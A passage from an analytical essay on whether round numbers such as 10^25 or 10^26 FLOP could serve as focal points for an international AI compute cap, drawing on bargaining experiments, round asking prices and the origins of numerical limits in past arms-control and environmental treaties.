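Players would have matched half the time by ignoring the labels and tossing a coin, so they did worse than chance when the payoffs differed by ten cents. In that version, the players who stood to gain from X chose it less often than the others did, as though deferring to each other, and this led to mismatches. With $6 or $10 at stake, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more, which also led to mismatches.

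This result is discouraging for powers of ten. Strangers could coordinate on the conspicuous label X when they had nothing to lose by choosing it, but they failed to once they had even ten cents to lose. A state that prefers a limit of 10^25 to one of 10^26 has much more than ten cents at stake.

Crawford and colleagues also tried games with a third option. The players sometimes matched more often than chance when the conspicuous label belonged to an option that paid both of them the same. Isoni and colleagues suspect that the equal payoffs partly explain this result. They distinguish focal points that rest on the payoffs, such as an equal split, from those that rest only on labels. Among compute limits, a power of ten is conspicuous because of how people write it, while a freeze or an equal limit is conspicuous partly because of what each side gets.

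### Claims on a table

In 2013 Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui published an experiment in which conspicuous cues still influenced players whose interests conflicted. Two players saw a grid of squares on a screen. One player's base was on the left, the other's was on the right, and discs worth different amounts of money lay between them. Each player secretly claimed some of the discs. If both claimed even one of the same discs, neither got anything. Otherwise, each kept what they had claimed.

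A disc's position did not affect the rules or the disc's value. In some games, however, one disc lay near each base, which gave the players an obvious rule of taking the disc on their own side. In others, both discs were equally far from the two bases. The table compares how much of the available money the players could expect to earn with and without the position cue.

| Values of the two discs | Left players claiming the near disc | Right players claiming the near disc | Money earned with the cue | Money earned without it |
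|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | – | – | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| £6 and £5 | 76% | 78% | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| £8 and £3 | 66% | 62% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| £10 and £1 | 66% | 52% | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Nearness helped a lot when the discs were equal in value, and it still helped when they were worth £6 and £5. When they were worth £10 and £1, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. So a cue can influence people whose interests conflict, but its influence weakens as the conflict grows.

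The games with four or eight discs are relevant to a negotiation with many possible outcomes. They allowed many more possible claims, but "take what is near you" was just as easy to see. Players with that cue did substantially better than players without it. They could also be cautious and leave a disc in the middle unclaimed, but two states that have to agree on one number have no equivalent option.

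Isoni, Sugden and Zheng also tested inequality without conflict, in what they call the pizza night game. One player earns more than the other wherever they meet, so they have no reason to disagree about the meeting place. Even when one earned 17 and the other 4, players agreed more often than in games where each preferred a different outcome, though less often than players with equal payments. Inequality made agreement less frequent, but conflict over which outcome to choose had a larger effect. If this carries over to compute, states may find it easier to agree on a cap that leaves one of them ahead than to choose between two caps that each favour a different state.

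### Which game a compute cap resembles

The two experiments differ partly in what the players think they are doing. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025) points out that Crawford's players saw two complete divisions of the money side by side, so they could see the inequality when they chose. The label was added to options that were already well defined. On the bargaining table, each player looked for something to claim, and the instructions referred to claims and agreement, which people associate with ordinary bargaining. The position of the discs also linked each player to a particular share, somewhat as if the nearer disc belonged to that player.

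The bargaining table is closer to a treaty negotiation in its general form, because states make claims and look for reasons to defend them. But a power of ten would not necessarily work like a nearby disc. A disc is near one player and far from the other, so both can use distance to decide who should take what. "10^26" is much more like the label X, because both states have to accept the same number and its roundness gives neither of them a claim to anything.

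A freeze matches nearness better than a round number does, because each party keeps what it already has. The comparison is imperfect, since a state may not know how much compute its rival has used, whereas the players could see every disc. Even so, the more encouraging of the two experiments supports the kind of cue a freeze relies on, while the other is the closer test of a round number.

The study from 2025 also tested how players reason. Its 100 participants played 24 games on the same sort of table, but if both players claimed a disc, they lost only that disc and kept their other winnings. Under this rule, an extra claim can never reduce a player's own winnings, so a player who thinks only about the best reply to the other's choice should claim every disc. Between 35% and 63% of players did so, depending on the game, and they were a majority in only four games. Most of the others claimed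 one of the two shares in the most equal division of all the discs, and players claimed near discs more often than far ones.

This is decent evidence for team reasoning, but it also suggests that relying on team reasoning is risky. In every game, at least a third of the players tried to take everything, even though they were free to cooperate.

Hidden preferences weaken focal points further. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) suspected that conflict looks more severe in the laboratory than in life because experimenters usually tell both players who will gain from which outcome. They therefore ran versions in which each player knew only his own values for the discs, or neither player's. According to the 2020 review, these players claimed the near disc less often than players in comparable games with full information. Governments hide how much they would give up, and these results offer no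 reason to think that such secrecy would make a conspicuous number more attractive.

### When the players can talk

Players cannot talk to each other in any of these games, which is the least realistic thing about them. In 2014 Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui let pairs bargain on the table for 90 seconds and see each other's current claims. A player could propose a division by claiming some discs, wait for a response and change the claims. If both were still claiming the same disc when time ran out, neither earned anything.

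The players rarely left a disc unclaimed. Among the divisions that used all the money, they tended to choose the most equal, and where several divisions tied on both counts, the position of the discs influenced who got the larger share. In one game described by the American Economic Association, the player favoured by the layout earned 10% more on average over 72 matches. Many pairs claimed the same valuable disc until one player withdrew just before the deadline.

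Schelling argued that conspicuous outcomes would matter in open talks too, because negotiators who run out of time must guess what the other will do. The cue did affect outcomes here, but Isoni and colleagues consider the effect second-order. If treaty talks worked the same way, a power of ten would help the parties choose between caps they already considered about equally good and equally fair. It could move a cap from 1.2 × 10^25 to 10^25, but it would be unlikely to persuade a state that needed 10^26 to accept a tenth of that. The evidence from players who could talk to each other therefore fits the rounding account better than the idea that powers of ten attract negotiators by themselves.

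Who gets to propose a number may matter more than whether it is round. In 1993, Russell Cooper and three colleagues reported on a two-player game in which, if the players coordinated, one would earn 600 points and the other 200, or the reverse. Without messages, the players reached the first player's preferred outcome in 19% of cases. When the first player could send a nonbinding message, the figure rose to 96%. It was 62% when the first player sent no message but moved first, even though the second player could not see the move. Both players evidently expected the first mover's preference to prevail. In treaty talks each side can make a counterproposal, so a state would gain this advantage only if its figure were the only serious one for some time.

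### Two conspicuous numbers at once

Negotiators who can talk may also face two conspicuous options, each supported by a good argument. *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game* (Bolton and Karagözoğlu, 2016) reports an experiment on this situation with 172 participants, most of them American business and economics undergraduates. In pairs, they played department heads who had ten minutes to divide a salary budget. The company had previously given 75% to the higher performer and 25% to the other. A quiz decided who was the higher performer, and the pair could then exchange offers and messages.

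The high performer could cite the old 75–25 split, and the low performer could ask for 50–50. Opening offers followed these arguments, but most settlements fell between the two. Bolton and Karagözoğlu also let some high performers make a final, take-it-or-leave-it offer. Low performers conceded more to them, but most settlements still fell between the two focal points.

If one state defended 10^25 and another 10^26, this pattern would lead them to something like 3 × 10^25. Both powers of ten would have influenced the talks, but neither would be in the treaty. The parties might still want a round number in between. A 1992 experiment by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, which Isoni and colleagues also review, suggests how this happens. Two players had to divide £10, which they could collect only by pooling four aces, and chance decided how many aces each held. Each player wrote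 down a demand, and both got nothing if the demands totalled more than £10.

When each player held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When the aces fell three to one, a player could demand an equal share or a share in proportion to the cards. Of those with three aces, 52% demanded £5 and only 12% demanded the proportional £7.50. Another 24% asked for £6, the nearest round number between those two amounts. This compromise was risky because 48% of the players with one ace demanded £5, and £6 plus £5 is more than £10. If the players had been able to talk, they could have resolved the mismatch.

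The £6 demand also shows that roundness comes in degrees. A person who has rejected £5 and £7.50 looks for the next simplest amount between them, a whole number of pounds. Negotiators who had rejected 10^25 and 10^26 would probably do the same, and might choose 3 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 rather than 3.2 × 10^25.

What counts as an equal split can depend on the unit. In experiments around 1980, Alvin Roth and his colleagues had two players divide 100 points, each of which gave its owner a 1% chance of winning a prize. The prize was worth more for one player than for the other. When each player knew only the value of his own prize, they were especially likely to split the points 50–50. When both players knew both values, they often gave more points to the one with the smaller prize, so that their expected winnings were equal. In one version, the experimenters expressed the prizes in chips and kept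 the cash value secret, and players tended to equalise their expected winnings in chips.

People in these experiments looked for equality in whatever unit they could both see. Similarly, a compute cap can be equal in FLOP but unequal in effect, because one state's developers get more capability out of each operation. If only the FLOP figures are public, the cap will look equal. If both states also had good information about algorithmic progress, the state with the weaker methods could argue for a higher cap.

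### Larger stakes, groups and different countries

Experiments with prizes of a few dollars are weak evidence of how states would negotiate over national security. Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen addressed part of this problem in 2015 by repeating Crawford's games with all payments divided by ten or multiplied by three. Larger payments made players more likely to follow the conspicuous label when their interests agreed, but not when their interests conflicted. Tripling a small sum is a modest test, but the result gives no support to the hope that people with conflicting interests will follow a conspicuous number more readily when more is at stake.

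Schelling's examples from diplomacy mostly involve committees and governments, while the players in these experiments usually decide alone. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng had pairs of people make each choice together in some of the games from the Crawford and Isoni experiments. The pairs chose the conspicuous option more often than individuals did, especially when the payments were nearly equal. This is mildly encouraging for delegations, but a delegation also answers to ministries, companies and a legislature at home, and its members may disagree about what counts as a good outcome.

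The players in most experiments share a country and often a university. Schelling thought his respondents might have favoured Grand Central Station as a meeting place in New York because he had questioned them in New Haven, Connecticut. In 2014, Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing compared Americans and Indians in a game with three options. One option favoured the first player, another favoured the second, and the third paid both the same middling amount. The equal option was the most common choice when no label stood out. When the experimenters made one of the unequal options conspicuous, Indians were more likely than Americans to follow it. Americans responded more strongly when the equal option was conspicuous.

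The same cue can thus affect people in two countries differently, even when everyone can see it. The experiment included no Chinese players, so it does not show how Chinese and American officials would respond to each other. But it weakens the assumption that a number will work as a focal point merely because both delegations recognise it as round. Each delegation would also need some idea of how much weight the other gives to roundness compared with fairness.

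Sugden has cited two Cold War events as evidence from real confrontations. The United States did not intervene when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, and the Soviets retreated in the Cuban missile crisis. In an interview with the American Economic Association, he suggested that the superpowers may have tacitly conceded each other's spheres of influence. If so, they followed a rule much like "take the disc on your side". However, both cases concern territory, where nearness is easy to see, and fear of nuclear war could explain the restraint just as well.

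### Round asking prices

Market data come from people bargaining over their own goods, often for larger sums than laboratory experiments pay. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2015), in *Cheap Talk, Round Numbers, and the Economics of Negotiation*, analysed millions of online bargaining interactions. Sellers posted an asking price, and buyers could respond with a lower offer. Items listed at a multiple of $100 drew offers 5% to 8% lower than items listed at nearby precise prices. The offers also came 6 to 11 days sooner, and the items were 3% to 5% more likely to sell.

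Backus and colleagues argue that a round asking price works as "cheap talk", the economists' term for a message that costs nothing to send and that nobody has to believe. When a seller who wants a quick sale asks for $500, buyers take this as a sign that he will accept less, and more of them make an offer. A patient seller has little reason to do the same, because he would attract lower offers and doesn't need a quick sale. A round price can therefore remain informative even though any seller could post one. The researchers found similar patterns in real estate sales.

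Sellers in the study chose their own prices, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of sellers or items that go with round prices. Still, the combined results are hard to explain by quality alone. Worse goods should attract lower offers, but there is no obvious reason those offers should also arrive sooner and lead to more sales.

On these figures, a precise price is a firmer opening position than a round one, even though the $2,507.63 asked by Schelling's car salesman invited the customer to take off the $7.63. The seller may lose that amount at the end of the negotiation, but it is only about 0.3% of the price. A round price may cost him 5% to 8% at the beginning, which is $125 to $200 on a $2,500 car.

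A state that opened treaty talks with "10^25" might therefore seem to have picked a convenient figure and to be willing to move. If it proposed 2 × 10^25 and explained which model and calculation the figure came from, its rival might expect more resistance. A state that wants a quick agreement could welcome seeming flexible, as the impatient seller does. A round number would be a poor way for a state to show that it cannot accept anything higher.

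A round number works as a signal only when people also use precise ones. Online sellers use both round and precise prices, so buyers can learn what the difference means. Drafters of compute limits nearly always write powers of ten, so a delegate who does the same reveals little about his government's patience. A demand for exactly 2.37 × 10^25 FLOP would also look odd, because outside estimates of a model's training compute are too rough to justify the last digits.

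The size of the effect doesn't transfer to exponents either. Buyers responded to a round price by offering a few per cent less, while a move from one power of ten to the next changes the cap tenfold. A government could be willing to give up 8% of its proposed limit and still refuse to change the exponent by one. To make a small concession, it has to propose a figure that isn't a power of ten, such as 8 × 10^25 or 1.5 × 10^26. Once both sides are proposing such figures, they have no particular reason to settle on a power of ten.

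## Round ceilings, freezes and baselines in earlier treaties

No government has negotiated a compute cap, but over the past century many have agreed on numerical limits for warships, missiles, pollution and public spending. Many of these limits are round numbers, but that alone is weak evidence that they were focal points, because negotiators may have started with existing levels and rounded them. Comparing each agreed number with the level when the talks began helps show whether this happened.

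### Battleships and the 5:5:3 ratio

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning large battleships. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by proposing that they stop these programmes, start no new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years, and base permanent limits on their navies' existing strength. Hughes turned this principle into round totals of 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 300,000 tons for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3.

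Japan's delegates accepted the idea but asked for 70% of the American total instead of 60%. They also refused to give up the Mutsu, a new battleship that Hughes had counted as unfinished and wanted scrapped. Japan eventually accepted 60% and kept the Mutsu. In return, the Americans could complete two more battleships and the British could build two. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw an advantage in mutual limits because they would also shrink the American fleet.

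The treaty text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the series Foreign Relations of the United States, lists every ship each power could keep. The table shows the three largest fleets after the additions for America and Britain, and the ceilings that would apply as the navies replaced their old ships.

| Power | Capital ships kept | Tonnage kept | Long-term ceiling (tons) | Ceiling in ships of 35,000 tons |
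|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 525,850 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Britain | 20 | 558,950 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 |

The treaty did not adopt Hughes's 500,000 tons, although it was rounder than the final figure and he had proposed it first. The American ceiling of 525,000 tons was within 850 tons of the fleet that the United States kept, and it equalled exactly fifteen ships of 35,000 tons, the largest size the treaty allowed for a new capital ship. Either calculation, or both, may have produced the figure.

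The delegates used the 5:5:3 ratio again for aircraft carriers, where they had little existing tonnage to go by. They treated every carrier built or under construction on the day the conference opened as experimental, and allowed the United States and Britain 135,000 tons each and Japan 81,000. At the maximum of 27,000 tons per ship, that was enough for five American carriers, five British and three Japanese. France and Italy each received 60,000 tons, which is not a whole number of such ships.

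The limit of 35,000 tons for a single capital ship was also close to what navies already had. Britain was allowed to keep the Hood, at 41,200 tons, but the next largest ships that anyone kept were Japan's Mutsu and Nagato, at 33,800. The limit was the next multiple of 5,000, less than 4% higher. The delegates made a similar exception for carriers, letting each power build two of up to 33,000 tons, which could be conversions of hulls already under construction. The United States used this exception for the Lexington and Saratoga, according to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site.

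None of these limits was round in metric tons. The treaty converts 35,000 tons to 35,560 metric tons, and it lists the French and Italian ships in metric tons. France and Italy, two of the five signatories, thus accepted a limit that was round only in the other signatories' unit, and a successor treaty in 1936 kept that limit. States could likewise accept powers of ten in FLOP if the states with the most compute wrote the first drafts.

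The same treaty also contains a freeze with no numerical limit. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in certain Pacific territories, or to strengthen those that existed on the day of signing. They could agree to this without measuring any fortifications, but they had to decide where the rule applied. They excluded Hawaii, Australia, New Zealand and Japan's main islands.

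### The 10,000-ton cruiser

For most smaller warships, including cruisers, the treaty set a maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. The tonnage limit is one of the few powers of ten in the history of arms control. The treaty does not explain it, but naval historians commonly trace it to Britain's Hawkins class, new cruisers of slightly under 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns, which the British wanted to keep. On this account, the delegates rounded up slightly from the tonnage of an existing ship and happened to reach a power of ten. That would match the way they treated battleships, although the closeness of the figures doesn't prove this explanation.

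Navies then built up to the 10,000-ton limit. According to the Wikipedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*, no navy was willing to build a smaller cruiser, and navies began competing to build cruisers of exactly that size. The treaty had limited the size of each cruiser but not the number. In 1930 the three largest naval powers agreed on further limits for their smaller warships, including cruisers.

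A compute cap on each training run, with no limit on the number of runs, would have the same weakness. Developers would have good reason to train right up to the cap, and those who had planned smaller runs might decide they needed one at the maximum too.

A maximum also gives everyone a reason to argue about measurement. According to Naval Gazing, tonnage is complicated to measure, and the powers needed a common standard. The treaty therefore has a section of definitions, including one for "standard displacement", the measure used for all its tonnage limits. Delegates negotiating a compute cap would need similar definitions of an operation and a training run, and each definition would matter to a developer near the limit.

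### From a freeze to equal ceilings

Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union also began with a freeze. In the Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they agreed not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July. The agreement set no total for these launchers, so the two governments did not have to agree on one. A protocol allowed 710 missile launchers on American submarines and 950 on Soviet ones. These limits followed from the forces each side had or planned, and were neither equal nor especially round.

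The freeze left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers, and the US Congress asked that any later treaty not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to a total of 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers. This number was also close to existing forces. When the two governments exchanged data in 1979, the United States declared a little under 2,300 and the Soviet Union a little over 2,500.

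The superpowers found it easier to agree on equality than to decide what should be equal. Brown and Zartman, in their chapter for Schuessler and van der Rijt's volume, note that they could have applied equality to the number of missiles, the types of missile or the number of defence sites. Brown and Zartman argue that numbers in diplomacy often stand in for rival principles that negotiators have not reconciled. Two states arguing over a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP might likewise disagree about whether the limit should halt the leader or let the follower catch up.

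The superpowers did choose a power of ten in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which they signed on the same day as the freeze. It allowed each of them 100 interceptor launchers at each of two sites, and neither had deployed that many. A round number may be easier to agree on when nobody has to dismantle anything to meet it, and a compute cap set well above every existing model would share this advantage. But a state that wanted to stop the race would dislike such a cap because it would restrain nobody at first.

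### When the rounder number lost

New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers. Mikhail Troitskiy, an arms control specialist writing in Schuessler and van der Rijt's collection, reports that senior negotiators did not find it difficult to agree on these ceilings. Neither side considered them a major concession, because each had already worked out what its strategy required. He reaches a similar conclusion about the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It contains dozens of numbers, and according to the accounts he consulted, most of them were not at all conspicuous.

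A limit of 1,000 warheads, a power of ten and a rounder number than 1,550, had support but did not lead to an agreement. Many people in Moscow and Washington claimed that a nuclear superpower needed at least as many warheads as all the smaller nuclear powers combined. Others maintained that it needed ten times as many as any one of them. Both arguments led to about 1,000. In Berlin in June 2013, President Barack Obama said that the United States could reduce its deployed strategic warheads by up to a third, which would have left a little over 1,000. Russia did not endorse the goal, citing American plans for missile defence.

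In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the superpowers also chose a limit that wasn't a power of ten, prohibiting underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. They gave no reason for the figure in the treaty, but 100 kilotons was an obvious alternative, so a preference for powers of ten evidently didn't decide the matter. They also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, since the yield of a test is hard to predict exactly. The parties to a compute cap might need a similar understanding for training runs whose size outsiders could only estimate.

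Another power of ten, an altitude of 100 km, has not settled where outer space begins. Russia wants the boundary there, but the United States prefers a physical distinction, in which a craft held up by its wings is in the atmosphere and one that stays up by orbiting is in space. According to Troitskiy, the dispute matters because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction in space. A definition based on flight would let an aircraft carry such weapons at very high altitude, while the 100 km line could rule out future American systems. Each government wants the definition that suits its own plans.

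### Zero

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed missiles that could hit Western Europe but not the United States. NATO planned to station similar American missiles in Europe. Soviet negotiators offered to freeze their missiles at the number already deployed if NATO cancelled its plan. NATO refused and demanded a return to the situation before the Soviet deployment, so each side was appealing to the status quo at a different date.

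The United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on zero. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, although the Soviet Union had to destroy more of them. The treaty still needed those two range figures to define which missiles it covered. The upper figure was fairly round and also roughly the distance a missile has to fly from Eurasia to reach North America. The proposed ban on superintelligence similarly needed a FLOP figure to define what it covered.

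Governments have also chosen zero for chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear tests. Zero is attractive partly because inspectors don't have to distinguish a permitted stock from an excessive one. Opponents of zero reply that a few hidden weapons matter far more when everyone else has none. Troitskiy therefore regards zero as a powerful focal point that can still be unstable, particularly for nuclear weapons.

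Troitskiy finds the same contest between principles in the talks on conventional forces in Europe. The Soviet side had more troops and equipment and wanted both alliances to cut by the same proportion, while NATO wanted them to end up with equal forces. The parties concluded the treaty soon after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted NATO's principle in 1988. In Troitskiy's cases, parties so often agree on a principle before the numbers that he considers numerical focal points fairly unimportant in arms control.

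### Cuts from a baseline

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that damage the ozone layer. Brown and Zartman set out several principles that could have guided it: an equal allowance for each person in the world, the same absolute cut for each country, or the same percentage cut for each country. The industrialised countries accepted percentages. They froze their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and agreed to cut it to 80% and then 50% of those levels. Developing countries received a ten-year delay and financial help. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out the gases.

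In such an agreement, the percentages are round, but the quantities that countries may use are calculated from past statistics and need not be. A group of European governments had used the same method in 1985, when they agreed in the Helsinki Protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. The parties do not have to agree on an absolute quantity, but they need to trust each other's baseline figures.

The choice of date also matters. The Montreal Protocol's baseline year, 1986, was the last complete year before the signing, so no country could raise its allowance by producing more during the talks. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1 January 1967. New Year's Day is a conspicuous date, but it also fell after the first tests of all five existing nuclear powers, which shows that the choice of a round date can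 depend on which states already have the weapons. Negotiators who wanted to freeze compute would have to choose between a past date and a future one, and a future date would encourage developers to rush through large training runs before it arrived.

Asking everyone to keep to existing practice can also let negotiators agree without resolving a technical dispute. When five Arctic countries negotiated an agreement to protect polar bears in the early 1970s, they could not agree on the boundary between national and international waters. Brown and Zartman recount that the Soviet Union proposed banning hunting wherever polar bears lived, except where traditional hunters had hunted before. The five governments accepted the proposal without having to draw the boundary.

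### One per cent of national income

Six states demanded a 1% limit on the European Union's budget. As the theory section described, Schuessler treats 1% as the only whole number in the range that all members might have accepted. But news reports from the time show that 1% was also very close to the existing budget, so the states may not have chosen it only because it was a whole number.

In December 2003 the six governments wrote to the European Commission asking that average spending from 2007 to 2013 stay at current levels and not exceed 1% of gross national income (Business Today, 2003). In the same week the Union adopted a 2004 budget of 0.98% of national income (Agence Europe, *Consensual adoption of austerity budget for 2004, at 0.98% of GNI*, 2003). The financial plan then in force would have allowed 1.10%. The overall ceiling was 1.24%, according to the Commission's reply, published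 as *Zes lidstaten bepleiten beperking nationale afdrachten aan Unie* (2003). At the end of the month, Agence Europe (2003) described the governments' demand as a call to freeze the budget at 1%.

The six had therefore rounded the status quo up from 0.98% to 1%. This doesn't refute Schuessler's reading, since "one per cent" was surely easier to defend than 0.98%. But the case cannot show that a round number attracts negotiators who don't already start close to it.

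EU leaders agreed in December 2005 on commitments of about 1.05% of national income. This result fits a pattern that Schuessler calls "x-plus-epsilon", though he does not derive the pattern from this case. Negotiators settle slightly above or below a conspicuous number so that they can claim to have won something. A state under pressure to accept 10^25 FLOP could similarly ask for 1.2 × 10^25 and present the difference at home as a success.

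Schuessler also expects simple numbers to matter most when negotiators need public support. A minister can tell voters that one per cent is enough, then tell other governments that voters will not allow more. This would be harder with 10^25 FLOP, because few voters know what a FLOP is. A slogan such as "nothing bigger than GPT-4" would work better.

### Splitting the difference

When parties defend two different numbers, they often meet halfway, and the result may or may not be round. In the 1996 talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the United States wanted a simple majority of a 51-member council, 26 votes, to be enough to order an inspection. China wanted two-thirds, or 34. They agreed on 30, which is the exact midpoint and a round number. Brown and Zartman find no general principle behind the choice, whose main merit was that it was neither side's original position.

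In the negotiations for the North American Free Trade Agreement, the three countries had to decide how much of a car's cost must come from within the region for it to cross borders duty-free. The United States asked for 65%, while Canada would not go above 60%. They settled on the midpoint, 62.5%. Choosing either of the rounder numbers, 60% or 65%, would have required one side to give in completely.

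Sudan's government and southern rebels, by contrast, did not settle at the midpoint. The rebels wanted the southern administration to receive 60% of the revenue from oil wells in the south, and the government wanted to keep 90%. The midpoint would have given the south 35%, but the 2004 agreement gave each side 50%. This is perhaps the best example of attraction of these cases, because the agreed number was far from the midpoint and did not come from any existing arrangement. But an equal split also appeals because it seems fair. A common cap on compute has some of the same appeal whether it is set at 10^25 or at 3 × 10^25.

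### The range of a cannon

The history of territorial waters shows that a numerical limit based on technology can outlast the reason for it. In the seventeenth century, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that a state should control only the waters it could police from land. This idea became the cannon-shot rule, under which a country's waters extended as far as its guns could fire. Governments interpreted the rule differently. Britain and the United States claimed three miles, France six and Russia twelve.

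Guns improved, but Britain still defended three miles at a conference in 1930. Louisiana and Texas took the rule more literally and passed laws in 1938 and 1941 that claimed 27 miles, on the grounds that modern artillery could reach that far. By the 1950s the Soviet Union, its allies and several Arab states were pressing for twelve miles. Brown and Zartman describe how a compromise of six miles of territorial waters plus a further six-mile fishing zone failed by a single vote in 1960. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 allowed twelve.

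The three-mile limit on territorial waters lasted long after guns could fire much farther, so a familiar number can outlast the reasoning behind it. But governments with other interests eventually challenged the limit by arguing that its reasoning was outdated. A compute cap justified by what models could do at 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would be open to the same challenge once developers could build more capable models with less compute.

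### Where the numbers came from

The table groups the main agreed limits by origin. The EU figure is the one that the six states demanded.

| Origin of the number | Case | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze without a stated total | Pacific fortifications, 1922 | Status quo on the day of signing |
| Freeze without a stated total | SALT I, land-based missile launchers | No new construction after 1 July 1972 |
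| Existing level, slightly rounded | Largest capital ship, 1922 | 35,000 tons |
| Existing level, slightly rounded | Largest cruiser, 1922 (probable origin) | 10,000 tons |
| Existing level, slightly rounded | EU budget demand, 2003 | 1% of national income |
| Existing fleet and a fixed ratio | American capital ships, 1922 | 525,000 tons |
| Equality, near existing forces | Vladivostok, 1974 | 2,400 launchers and bombers |
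| Each side's military planning | New START, 2010 | 1,550 warheads |
| Percentage of a past level | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 100%, 80%, then 50% of 1986 |
| Midpoint between two demands | Test-ban inspections, 1996 | 30 of 51 votes |
| Elimination of a class | INF Treaty, 1987 | Zero |
| No reason given in the treaty | Underground tests, 1974 | 150 kilotons |
| No reason given in the treaty | Missile interceptors, 1972 | 100 launchers per site |

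Existing forces or quantities explain more of these numbers than any other factor. Negotiators usually rounded the figure but seldom changed it much. This supports the rounding account set out earlier, in which the training compute of a current model would determine the approximate size of a cap, and a preference for round numbers would determine only the last digits.

The cases support a freeze more as a first step than as a final settlement. Equal ceilings later replaced the SALT I freeze, and cuts replaced the Montreal freeze. NATO rejected the Soviet offer of a freeze because the Soviet Union had already deployed its missiles and NATO had not. Whichever state was behind would raise the same objection to a freeze on compute.

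Powers of ten have a mixed record. Two of the treaty ceilings in the table, 10,000 tons and 100 launchers, are powers of ten. Proposals for a limit of 1,000 warheads and a space boundary at 100 km failed, and the superpowers chose 150 kilotons rather than 100. The 10,000-ton limit was just above the tonnage of an existing cruiser, if the usual account is right, and the 100-launcher limit was higher than the number either party had deployed.

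### Warheads in ones, compute in factors of ten

These treaties rounded their limits only slightly. The limit on capital ships was less than 4% above the size of the largest Japanese battleships, and the 1% budget was about 2% above the existing one. The nearest powers of ten are much further from GPT-4's training compute, so negotiators who rounded as little as their predecessors would choose 2 × 10^25.

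Arms negotiators count individual weapons, so they could move a limit from 1,550 warheads to 1,500 or 1,600 to satisfy military leaders or legislators. Nobody would have proposed 10,000 as the next step up. People who work with compute are used to exponents, and a change of 4% is smaller than the error in most outside estimates of a training run. They may therefore accept much coarser rounding than arms negotiators did. The earlier treaties cannot show whether they would, because none of the parties had to choose a limit from a range of several orders of magnitude.

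Ships and launchers also still exist after a treaty takes effect. The Washington signatories could list each battleship by name and sink it or break it up, and satellites could count missile silos. A training run, however, ends and leaves behind only a model and some records. A freeze on launchers could work without a stated total because each side could see roughly what the other had, which would be much harder with compute.

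### The talks that failed

Every case in the table except the EU demand comes from a concluded agreement, which could distort the pattern in either direction. If round numbers help states to agree, they will be more common in treaties than in negotiations as a whole. If talks often collapse because each side insists on its own round number, the table will leave out most of those failures. The failed proposals above offer a partial check, but scholars remember them because they were prominent, and nobody has a full list of the numbers that governments proposed and abandoned.

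The choice of examples adds another bias. Most of the recent literature used here comes from researchers who set out to study focal points, so they would notice conspicuous numbers. Troitskiy was also looking for focal numbers, which gives more weight to his finding that most figures in arms control are not focal. However, his evidence about New START comes from negotiators who reached an agreement, and they may remember the numbers as easier to agree on than they were.

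A researcher would need the opening offers, existing quantities and outcomes of many negotiations, including failed ones, to test properly whether powers of ten attract negotiators. Even then, most of the negotiations would involve ranges too narrow to contain more than one power of ten. They could show whether negotiators like to round to a nearby power of ten, but would be little help in predicting how negotiators would choose between 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26.

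## How 10^25 and 10^26 entered domestic law

Unlike the treaty negotiators of the last century, lawmakers setting compute thresholds have to choose between figures ten or a hundred times apart. Since 2023 they have mostly chosen 10^25 or 10^26. Their choices are the closest real evidence of how officials settle on a compute number. But each government set its own rule without having to persuade a rival, and most of the rules only require developers to report on or test their models. A government that found its figure five times too high could lower it without anyone else's agreement. Domestic law is therefore good evidence of which numbers officials find natural, but not of which ones a reluctant rival would accept.

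### From named models to a number

The first American attempt to draw such a line used the names of models. In July 2023 several AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied them only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to models more powerful than the best one the signing company had already produced. Neither document contained a compute figure. The July line resembles a limit on frontier models, while the September line resembles a freeze because each company's duties began at its own current level.

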